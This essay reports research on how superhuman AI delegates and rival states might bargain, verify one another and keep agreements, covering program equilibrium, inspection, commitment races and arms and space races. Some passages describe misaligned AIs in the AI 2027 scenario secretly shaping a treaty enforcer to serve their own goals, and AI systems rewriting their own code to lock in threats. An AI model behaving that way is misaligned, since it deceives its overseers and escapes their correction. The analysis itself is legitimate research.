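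Simulation can also work if a program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after an average of 20 steps. This is harder with three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that if each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows.

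Even parties that can read each other perfectly have to choose which deal to make. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* cites a general result that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the common fund, programs could therefore make 60 parties contribute while the other 40 keep their units. The contributors would end with 3 units each and the others with 4. The parties would still have to decide which 40 keep their units.

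Companies and governments can use a slower form of the same idea, since one company can read another's bylaws. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that intuition is a poor guide to whether two designs will cooperate, even when each side can see exactly how the other operates. Some designs that seem bound to defect against each other cooperate, and vice versa.

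All of this depends on readable code, and on hardware that runs the code its owner has shown. The comparison and the proof are both worthless if a party can show a cooperative program and run a different one, or if it has a second system that nobody has inspected, which rival states would find especially hard to rule out. The parameters of a neural network are also much harder to reason about than a program of a few lines, so the parties might have to leave the final decision to a simpler program that both can check.

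### An enforcer that both sides build

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines several of these ideas. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Both countries gradually replace their AI chips with tamper-evident ones that run only Consensus-1. They destroy their old chips at the same rate so that neither gains an advantage.

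An enforcer of this kind could inspect secret sites in both countries and report only whether each was keeping its promises. Human inspectors could hardly do that, since each government would suspect them of passing secrets to the other. The enforcer might also control who can expand. One commenter on another scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), assumes that rival AIs would build their own chip factories only when humans or Consensus-1 allowed it.

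In *AI 2027*, the plan ends badly for people because the two AIs that design Consensus-1 are misaligned and make it serve their own goals. If the AIs were aligned, the same arrangement could serve the two governments. The governments would need to trust the chips and the factories that make them, and to be sure that no old chips remain hidden. They would also have to agree on a starting point. A treaty that fixes the balance of power at signing favors whoever is ahead at the time, so a country that expects to be stronger in a year has reason to wait.

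*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, makes the less drastic proposal that each state keep its own AI agents but build them to obey the treaties it has signed. The article suggests that this could make possible some agreements on advanced AI that are otherwise out of reach, if states can overcome the technical, legal and political obstacles. One is deciding how an agent should interpret a treaty in cases its drafters didn't foresee. Rivals would also need proof that the agents are built this way, so the proposal still depends on inspection.

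### Can present models use these devices?

In 2013 programmers held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which the programs could read one another's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the programs were so bad at analysing code that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models have since made this kind of analysis much easier.

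*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict. Newer models may do better, but an error rate of 12 per cent would be far too high for a treaty.

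The researchers also asked another model, Kimi K2, to write cooperative, deceptive or simply selfish programs that could read a rival's earlier code. They then calculated which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle into either cooperation or deception, depending on where it started. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the selfish type took over even though the code was visible.

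Glass replaced code with short strategies in plain language. In each round, a language model read both players' strategies and decided whether one player would split 60 units equally with the other or keep them all. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those who would share with it finished first, always sharing finished eighth, and always keeping finished last. When two copies of the winning strategy met, their instructions were equally consistent with sharing and keeping, and the model decided that they would share. Having a model interpret strategies is more flexible than using proofs, but the model can misread them, and the ranking depends on which nine strategies were entered.

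Other devices do not require reading code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Without any device, all the models defected throughout. The study then tried repeated play, reputations, contracts and a mediator that players could let decide for them. Contracts and mediation worked best, while cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when the models kept changing partners.

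Contracts and mediators can make cooperation the best choice even for a completely selfish player. Suppose a contract makes a player who defects alone pay 1.5 to the other. Cooperating then earns 2 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector, while defecting earns 1.5 and 1 respectively, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator might announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player then does best by delegating if the other does. The models mostly cited self-interest to explain their choices, and cooperation became more common when Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition that rewarded the most successful models. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that researchers and regulators should make mediation part of the design of AI agents. But in all these experiments the researchers guaranteed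 that the contract or mediator would do what it promised, which real parties would have to secure for themselves.

Parties may benefit from even partial knowledge of one another. For example, a company might let others question its model without showing them its parameters. Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial knowledge by giving each program only a belief about which program it faced. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs spread.

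## Why might even very capable parties fail to agree or to keep an agreement?

The Coase theorem assumes free bargaining, clear rights, rational parties, perfectly enforceable contracts and preferences that everyone knows, as Bar-Gill and Engel note in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (2016). Superhuman delegates could be rational enough, but intelligence alone wouldn't let them learn what a rival wants to hide or make a promise binding where no court can enforce it. Capable parties may also race to commit first, leave the work an agreement requires to others, or disagree about which agreement is fair.

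### Hidden values

Suppose a seller owns a machine and a buyer may have a better use for it. Each knows what the machine is worth to them, but thinks its value to the other is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. This is true for half of all such pairs, with an average gap of 1/3, so perfect bargaining would produce an average gain of 1/6 across all pairs.

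Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller make every worthwhile trade if both act in their own interest, may refuse to take part and receive no money from outside. The theorem applies whenever the range of values the buyer might place on the good overlaps with the seller's, and neither party can rule out any value within the other's range.

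A seller whose machine is worth 0.4 to her can get a better price by acting as if it were worth more, and a buyer can do the same by acting as if it were worth less. A procedure could reward them both for honesty, but in this example an outsider would have to pay at least 1/6 per pair to fund the rewards, which is the entire gain from trade.

The best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens in 9/32 of pairs, with an average gain of 1/2, so the average gain across all pairs is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the ideal. The trades that fail are the less valuable ones, but they make up 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades.

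A simple procedure does this well. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2.

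More intelligent parties couldn't beat 84 per cent by inventing a better procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite covered all procedures by showing that an honest one can reproduce the result of any other. In the honest version, both parties tell a go-between their true values, and the go-between works out what they would have done in the original bargaining. Proving that no honest procedure is fully efficient therefore proves the same for every procedure. The theorem also assumes that both parties already calculate perfectly.

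A superhuman system might guess a rival's value from other evidence, such as past purchases, but an equally capable rival would hide or falsify that evidence. Efficient trade is sometimes possible when there are only a few possible values. For example, if the machine is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 works, because both accept in the one case where they should trade. But even a small chance of values in between makes full efficiency impossible again.

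*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that the losses caused by private values disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows. These losses are therefore more likely to persist between two governments, or between the only two companies that make a component, than among millions of households with AI delegates.

### Hidden strength

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things the two sides could have divided, there is always some settlement both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops rational leaders from reaching one. He found two explanations convincing: leaders have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or they can't commit to keeping the settlement.

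Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country B has an 80 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 40 per cent chance if it is weak, so it expects to get 70 from a war if strong and 30 if weak. Only B knows which it is. Country A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is strong. A could offer 70, which B would accept in either case, and keep 30. If A offers only 30, it keeps 70 when B is weak and gets an average of 10 from a war when B is strong. The low offer is worth 55 to A on average, so A makes it and accepts a one in four risk of war.

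A has made no error, and B can't prevent the war by announcing that its army is strong, because it would say the same if its army were weak. Proof would help, and in many situations being able to prove strength is enough, because a strong party will show its evidence and everyone will take silence as a sign of weakness.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which inspections fail to prevent a fight. Inspectors who assess B's army would also discover a weak point that A could attack. Suppose A offers B 75 if the inspectors find a strong army, and B would lose 20 if A attacked the weak point. Letting the inspectors in would then leave B with 55, so B would rather fight and get 70.

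In their solution, each party hands its decisions, including what private information to reveal, to a program that can read the other programs, as in program equilibrium. B's program reveals the strength of B's army only if A's program will carry out the agreed plan, which includes leaving the weak point alone. B then gets 75 and A gets 25. If A submits a different program, B's program reveals nothing and punishes A. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it, including fully efficient outcomes. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply because the parties can verify what they are told and don't have to reward one another for honesty. The seller and buyer with values of 0.4 and 0.6 could each prove their figure and trade at 0.5.

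DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an ideal that no present institution or AI system can meet. Rivals would still need proof of which code is running, but showing the code may reveal the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AI systems in a sealed box, where the copies read each other in full and report only what both programs allow. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. Systems from separate developers might still be unable to understand each other's commitments. Reading a program also can't confirm how many tanks a country has, so some inspectors would still have to visit the army.

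### A rival that is growing stronger

Even perfect information would not prevent every conflict. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims in 1939 and concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him. Powell also cites Fearon's observation that both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

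Fearon's other explanation, the inability to commit, can account for such cases. Suppose an established power and a rising power dispute land that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of its value. The established power would have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. If it fought now, it could expect 70 per cent of 800, or 560. If the two powers made peace and the established power received 60 a year, it would get 600 in total. The rising power would get 400, compared with the 240 it could expect from a war now. Both would therefore prefer this deal to war.

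But the rising power has no reason to keep the deal after the first year. By then the established power could expect only 24 a year from fighting and would have to accept any offer above that. Even if the rising power gives up all 100 in the first year, the established power can count on only 316 over the ten years. The established power therefore attacks at once, although both sides know all the facts and would be better off with a lasting peace. Fearon argues that growth alone doesn't cause the war, since the rising power could share its gains if it could commit to doing so.

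Whether the established power does better by fighting depends partly on how fast power shifts. If its chance of winning fell only to 65 per cent, it could get 100 in the first year and 52 in each of the others, for a total of 568, slightly more than it would get by fighting. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that look different. A concession can itself cause such a shift. For example, a side that gives up strategic ground like the Golan Heights faces a stronger opponent in the next dispute. Giving up an advanced chip factory might have a similar effect.

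Powell applies similar reasoning to things that two parties can't divide, such as a throne. The parties could avoid the destruction of a war by holding a lottery with the same odds of winning, but the loser might then prefer to fight.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a reply to the argument about rising powers, from Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They consider countries that gain power by investing in weapons. If rivals can see the investment before it makes the country stronger, they can threaten to attack, and the country will not start investing. In the article's example, the rising power would end up with 240 instead of 400 if it started a visible build-up. Debs and Monteiro conclude that war requires uncertainty about the build-up. Iran, for instance, says its nuclear programme is peaceful, and it would say this whether or not it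 wanted a bomb.

This makes inspection more valuable, but power can also shift through ordinary economic growth, which countries are unlikely to give up. Advanced AI makes economic and military development harder to tell apart, because the same data centre could be used to design medicines or weapons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Even if the great powers avoid war, a declining party could use the same reasoning to justify sabotage or an embargo.

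Superhuman systems could detect build-ups earlier, and a merged system or a jointly built enforcer could hold the rising power to its promise of 60 a year. The enforcer would have to remain effective after the balance of power changed, when the stronger party would have a motive to remove it and more means to do so. Superhuman research could also make shifts in power faster, and the parties would then need stronger commitments than they do today.

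### Races to commit first

The ability to make firm commitments can itself cause conflict. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units. If neither binds itself in advance, they take 50 each. If one binds itself to demanding 60 and the other finds out in time, the other does best to accept 40. If both bind themselves to demanding 60 before either learns of the other's commitment, they fight and end up with 10 each.

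Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences may hurry to bind themselves in this way. Such an agent gives in to a threat it can no longer prevent, so a rival gains by making the threat first. He compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Which party counts as first depends on what they have learned about each other, not strictly on when they commit. Both would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

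Capable systems would see this danger and could allow for it. With the payoffs above, a system gains by binding itself only if the other is less than 25 per cent likely to do the same. If each binds itself with exactly that probability, they clash one time in 16 and together lose an average of 5 of the 100 units. If a clash left each system with −150 units instead of 10, the probability of each binding itself would fall to 5 per cent and the average loss to 1 unit. So among well-informed systems, a more destructive conflict could do less damage on average, because they would risk it less often.

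That calculation assumes that both systems know the payoffs and can predict each other. Kokotajlo worries that systems might commit before they have worked this out, because a system that keeps thinking may find that its rival has already committed. AI systems could also bind themselves more firmly than people can, by changing their own code. People rarely carry out extreme threats, partly because they care about their reputations, but he doubts that reputation would restrain AI systems as much. He presents this argument as tentative and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

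*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued for the claim in its title in April 2025, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The proposed solution might still stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster, but it assumes that both sides can think clearly about what to commit to.

Better verification would reduce the risk. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. They clash because of the delay between one AI's commitment and the other's discovery of it. Verification that shortens this delay leaves less time for such accidents, but it doesn't remove the reward for committing first.

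### Making a clash less harmful

If parties can't be sure of avoiding incompatible demands, they may be able to agree in advance to make a clash less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert. If both demand it and send their armies, each gets a payoff of −3 from the war. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The incentives are the same as in the example with 100 units, on a different scale.

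The countries could also send only their leaders to make their demands unarmed. If both did this, they would avoid war and get 1 each. But an unarmed country loses 5 to an armed one, so neither will disarm alone.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both governments instruct their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war, at −3. The commissions then weigh the same payoffs as before, so they should demand the desert just as often. A country that alone demands the desert still gets 2. But if both demand it, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

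Neither government has to know these probabilities. A safe Pareto improvement leaves every party at least as well off as before, however its representatives would have bargained. It requires the instructions to be visible and conditional, so that neither government disarms unless the other does. It also assumes that the commissions ignore any choice that is always worse than another, and that they behave the same way in two games with the same structure. A commission that secretly cared about the real outcome might demand the desert every time, because a clash is now harmless.

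A related method protects a party from threats by giving its AI system an extra goal, called a "surrogate goal". Suppose the system cares as much about a worthless token as about its owner's factory. A blackmailer can then get just as much by threatening the token, and if the blackmailer carries out the threat, the factory survives. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in 2016.

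The main attraction of these methods is that they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. But *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* acknowledges that parties may not adopt them even when all would benefit. If conflict becomes less damaging, a party may make bigger demands, so its rivals may refuse to take part. Surrogate goals might also work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) finds that even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be computationally hard.

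A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves. Its author expects they probably would, but worries that people or earlier AIs could rule out these methods by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If the system then faced a threat when it couldn't reach anyone, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. That is a plausible reason to study these methods early, though it also shows how much their usefulness depends on decisions people make before the systems become very capable.

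### Staying out of the agreement

So far, everyone affected has taken part in the bargaining. The economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson asked what happens if parties can stay away (*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, 1997). In their model, each party first decides alone whether to join, and then those who have joined bargain perfectly among themselves.

Suppose a public good costs 9.5 and is worth 1 to each of 100 parties. If all of them join and share the cost, each pays 0.095 and gains 0.905. But a party that stays out while the other 99 pay gains the full 1, so each party has a reason to leave. Members of any group larger than ten have the same reason. In a group of exactly ten, each member pays 0.95 and gains only 0.05, but nobody leaves, because the remaining nine would not buy the good. The other 90 parties benefit without paying.

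This result is efficient because the good gets made, but everyone would rather be among the 90 who stay out. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten who join, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over another. Parties might also all stay out because they expect too few others to join, and they would be right. If all 100 decide separately and join with the same probability, that probability is about 0.6 per cent in the only equilibrium where anyone might join. The chance that at least ten join is then less than one in a billion.

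Even a small cost of joining removes the efficient equilibrium. If joining costs 0.06, each of the ten would end with −0.01 and prefer not to join. The whole group would lose a good with a net value of 90.5 because ten parties would not spend a total of 0.6 on joining. Dixit and Olson found the same weakness in their model and concluded that the Coase theorem's claim to universal efficiency is doubtful.

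AI delegates could reduce the cost of joining to almost nothing, which would restore the efficient equilibrium. They could also list the parties in order and assign the work to ten of them, but those ten would still have to accept that their rivals gain twenty times as much as they do. Over many projects, the parties could take turns doing the work.

The members could instead announce that they will buy the good only if all 100 join. But once ten or more have joined, they would gain by buying it anyway, so the others won't believe the announcement unless the members can bind themselves. Programs that each contribute only if all the others do would make the announcement credible. However, a party could first bind itself to staying out, hoping the rest would change their plans, which would start another commitment race. Dixit and Olson end by outlining a form of coercion.

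Being able to exclude those who don't pay doesn't always solve the problem. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, studied goods such as a private club, whose owners can turn people away. They found cases in which the only equilibrium is inefficient even with clear property rights and free bargaining, because some parties do better by letting others build the good and negotiating access afterwards. If admitting another member costs the builders nothing, they will accept a low price rather than leave a place empty.

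The cost of preparing for negotiations can also discourage parties from starting them. Suppose two sides would equally split a deal worth 10, but one must first spend 6 on preparations and the other 1. Together they would gain 3, but the first side would lose 1, so it has no reason to prepare. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2001) shows why the two can't solve this by bargaining over who pays for the preparations, since that negotiation would need its own preparations and raise the same problem. Cheap AI negotiators would make this matter less, except where preparing means gathering expensive evidence or opening secret sites to inspection.

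### Too many acceptable agreements

Like programs that read each other, parties that meet repeatedly can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Game theorists call this the "folk theorem", and it holds if the parties care enough about the future. Suppose two firms share 100 a year, but would get only 10 a year each if their cooperation broke down. A firm that receives 30 could seize the whole 100 once and then get 10 a year. It does better by keeping the agreement if it values next year's income at least 78 per cent as much as this year's. Splits of 70–30, 50–50 and 30–70 can therefore all last.

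The theorem doesn't determine which arrangement the firms will choose, and more patient firms have more arrangements to choose from. If they value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, even a firm with only 19 would keep the agreement. Parties that plan further ahead could therefore keep more agreements, which gives them more to argue about.

An appeal to fairness may not settle a dispute, because plausible rules for a fair split can give different answers. Suppose two systems have 100 units of computing power to divide and get nothing without a deal. The first can use every unit, while the second can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution is the division with the largest product of the two gains, which gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. Each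 rule follows from a short list of plausible principles. But if each system commits to the rule that suits it better, their demands add up to about 117 units. Kokotajlo uses these two rules in an example where two AIs promise to punish unreasonable demands, define "unreasonable" differently and end up in an all-out war.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead both systems to the same rule. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different beliefs or reason differently with limited computing power, and that there might be no single rational way to act. An outsider can find it just as hard to choose good rules for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, observe that when games have several equilibria, it is unclear which game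 would be better for a given party.

A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda thought that smart agents could solve this by choosing how often to accept unfair demands. For instance, the second system could accept a demand for 67 with a probability of just under 75 per cent. The first system would then get slightly less than 50 on average, so it would have no reason to demand more than 50. If it demanded 67 anyway, the deal would still go through about three times in four. The agenda's author replied that the first system might have committed itself earlier, when it expected a different response. So the policy limits the damage from unfair demands, but it fully deters them only if rivals know about it before they decide what to demand.

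People could choose a common rule before they build the systems. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that leaving the problem to the AI systems isn't safe, even if they are aligned. He thinks their developers are better placed to coordinate, by making separate systems compatible or by building one joint system. The joint system seems better to him for everyone overall, although developers may have some reasons to prefer separate ones. Agreeing early would also be easier in one respect, because developers who don't yet know whose system will be able to use all 100 units have less reason to insist on a particular rule.

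### People who can't take part

Even a perfect agreement can harm people who had no part in making it. The economist Holcombe describes politics as a bargain among people who can negotiate easily with one another, while high transaction costs exclude everyone else. Affordable AI delegates could bring many of the excluded people into the negotiations, but not those who haven't been born yet.

Suppose ten owners can build a plant that earns each of them 5 and causes 200 of damage a century later. If the people harmed could bargain with the owners, they would pay up to 200 to stop the plant, and the owners would accept anything over 50. They can't, so the plant is a good deal for everyone in the negotiation. Better bargaining could even make things worse. If all ten owners must consent, a quarrel over how to divide the profits might have stopped the plant, but capable delegates would settle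 that quarrel quickly.

One owner who cared about later generations could refuse to take part. It would turn down its share of 5 if it gave losses to later generations more than 2.5 per cent of the weight it gave its own gains. But the other nine owners could offer it up to 45 more to change its mind, so it would be certain to hold out only if it gave those losses more than 25 per cent of the weight of its own gains.

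The owners could also appoint an AI system to speak for future people and give it a veto. It would have to estimate what those people will want. The present owners, not future people, could correct, reward or dismiss it, and if all ten wanted the plant enough, they could agree to take the veto away.

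## Which problems would remain in a rich and peaceful world?

Suppose AI makes every family in a town ten times richer. Builders can put up ten times as many houses, but only one house can have the best view of the bay. If its owner auctions it, bids rise with incomes, and the family that would have won before probably still wins, but pays ten times as much. The town as a whole loses nothing, because the seller keeps the money. But if the house has no owner and goes to whoever reaches it first, families will spend money on faster cars, and that money is wasted for every family but the winner.

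Greater wealth doesn't end contests over rank, because only one party can come first, or over security, because a state's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals. It also doesn't end contests over things that nobody owns yet. According to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*, the United States and China are competing for the Moon's south pole, which probably holds water ice, and whoever arrives first could gain influence over who uses it later. The Lowy Institute's *After Artemis II the real lunar race is just getting started* lists many other contestants, including India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and several companies, some of which are racing only to be included.

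The losses from such contests would be easy to overlook. A world that became 100 times richer and wasted half its wealth on rivalry would still be 50 times richer. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of the best one people could achieve. He thinks people neglect such shortfalls partly because a shortfall is much subtler than a catastrophe.

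### The race for space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how settlers would behave if they spread from star to star for a very long time. A ship lands at an unoccupied star and founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches ships to stars further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, so the first to land takes it. Colonies make their own decisions and have different goals.

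These assumptions imply that the front of the expansion would speed up, whatever the first settlers intended. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 ships and two survive to found new colonies. A colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, or aim for stars a little further away. It would lose more ships, but as long as more than one survived on average, its descendants would multiply and pull ahead. They would then form the front, and the same reasoning would apply to them. The pace would stop rising only when an average of one ship in each 1,000 survived.

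Hanson writes the number of surviving ships per colony as

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the colony's resources after fixed costs, *C* is the cost of each ship and *A* is the number of ships it must launch for one to arrive. Settlers at the front travel as fast as they can while keeping *G* at 1. They also pay heavily for tougher ships. If one ship in a trillion survives the journey, halving the danger at every point along the way raises the odds to one in a million. A colony would therefore pay up to a million times as much for each of the tougher ships.

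Colonies that fall behind keep their ancestors' priorities, so they try to catch up instead of building something that lasts. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Projects such as collecting most of a star's light might take too long to interest colonists who are racing to expand, so much would remain for slower settlers. Hanson hardly considers these settlers, though he notes that a second wave travelling at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume that the first wave covers.

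It would be better to divide the stars before anyone leaves and travel at a less wasteful speed. A formula in *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives an idea of the savings. If a civilisation builds probes from a fraction *f* of its matter and turns the rest into energy to launch them, the probes' greatest possible speed is √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Suppose two parties each have enough matter for 100 probes. If each builds 50, the probes can travel at 87 per cent of the speed of light. If each builds only 10, they can travel at 99.5 per cent. The parties tie in both cases, but in the faster race each reaches a fifth as many places.

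Sandberg also gives reasons to doubt Hanson's conclusion. Ships could fly directly from one galaxy to another, so there would be few generations of colonies for selection to act on. If two parties start at the same time and know each other's resources, the richer one can match every probe the poorer one sends and make its own faster. The poorer party then has little to gain from an open race and might accept a small share of the stars in exchange for staying out. But it could also try launching early and in secret.

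The race for the Moon has already begun, and a race for the rest of the solar system could follow within decades. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that the first Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, was probably 10 to 35 years away and could give its builder a decisive advantage. Another commenter was unsure whether settling the solar system would favour the first mover more than ordinary economic growth does.

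Races to other stars would probably start much later. Hanson's model suggests that settlers shouldn't leave in earnest until growth at home slows. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, a ship gains by waiting a year if the wait raises its speed by about a billionth of the speed of light. This leaves time to reach an agreement, but it has to be reached before the ships leave, because ships travelling at close to the speed of light would be hard to catch if they broke a later one. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, an essay for general readers, that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

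This is the most speculative of the contests in distance and time. Its logic is sound if many independent groups expand for long enough and nobody can enforce claims to empty stars. We don't know whether those conditions will hold, and Hanson himself says he left out property rights and other coordination among colonies.

### Arms that neither side wants

Arms build-ups are much easier to imagine. Suppose two states compete over benefits worth 200 a year, such as better trade terms and influence over their neighbours, and divide them in proportion to their military spending. If each spends 50, each gets 100 and keeps 50 after paying for its arms. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. For example, a state that cut its spending to 40 would get about 89 and keep about 49.

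If both spent only 5, each would still get 100 and keep 95. But a state that secretly raised its spending to 27 would get 169 and keep 142, so the lower spending lasts only if each state can see what the other is doing and respond. The two states can waste a combined 90 a year even while they remain at peace.

Becoming richer helps only if the stakes grow more slowly than the economy. If both economies grow tenfold and the opposing interests are still worth 200, each state still spends 50, which is a tenth of its former share of income. If those interests are now worth 2,000, each state spends 500, the same share as before. In space or in AI, the stakes might grow faster than the economy, and the share would then rise.

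More rivals also increase the waste in this example. If ten states compete for the 200, each spends 18, receives 20 and keeps only 2. There is some historical evidence that competition among many states puts more pressure on them. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data and finds that states adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated, because they wanted to avoid being open to attack or coercion. But the study covers technology in general, and much of what states adopted under this pressure presumably also made their citizens richer, unlike missiles that only cancel out a rival's missiles.

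Superhuman systems that serve their states faithfully would recommend the same 50, and they could produce the weapons faster. They could also make defence so much cheaper than attack that a state could protect itself and stop. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, because that depends on technology that nobody has invented. The incentive already exists, and describing it requires no speculation about digital minds or distant stars. Better inspection and firmer commitments may or may not weaken it in time.

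### Ideals that everyone shares

For moral reasons, people often want things that bring them no personal benefit, such as an end to poverty in a distant country. Christiano (2020) points out in *Moral public goods* that people can free ride on others' contributions to such goals, just as they can with a shared park.

He imagines a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself. He therefore keeps the coin, because giving it away is worth only 1% as much to him as keeping it.

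Now suppose all 1,000 nobles bind themselves to give a coin each. The peasants receive 1,000 coins, which each noble values as much as 10 coins of his own. Every noble would prefer this to everyone keeping their money, although none of them would give anything alone. A noble who stayed out while the other 999 gave would do slightly better, with the equivalent of 10.99 coins. The agreement needs at least 101 nobles to be worth more to each of them than the coin he gives.

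The gains shrink as the peasants become richer. If each person's welfare grows with the logarithm of income, the nobles would most prefer a tax of about 45 per cent, with the revenue shared equally among everyone. This would leave the two classes with equal total incomes. Christiano thinks his argument supports a tax of around this size, but not one that takes nearly everything.

The problem may become more important as people get richer. Once they have met their own needs, they may have to decide how to use resources they will never see. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, or with something that everyone values a thousandth as much, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all chose the civilisations instead, each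 would get a thousand times as much value by their own standards.

Superhuman systems would not necessarily reach such an agreement. Among 1,000 parties, a contract that needs every signature fails if a single party refuses, like the common fund that paid out only if everyone gave. A contract that needs only 900 signatures can survive 100 refusals, but it tempts each party to let others sign. A party gains 8 by signing if exactly 899 others have signed, and loses 0.99 if 900 or more have. There is only one equilibrium in which all parties sign independently with the same nonzero probability, and in it the contract succeeds about a third of the time. Forethought finds that one-time contracts of this kind usually fail in populations of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous. Paying signers a small compensation when the contract fails hardly helps, because free riders hope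 it will succeed without them.

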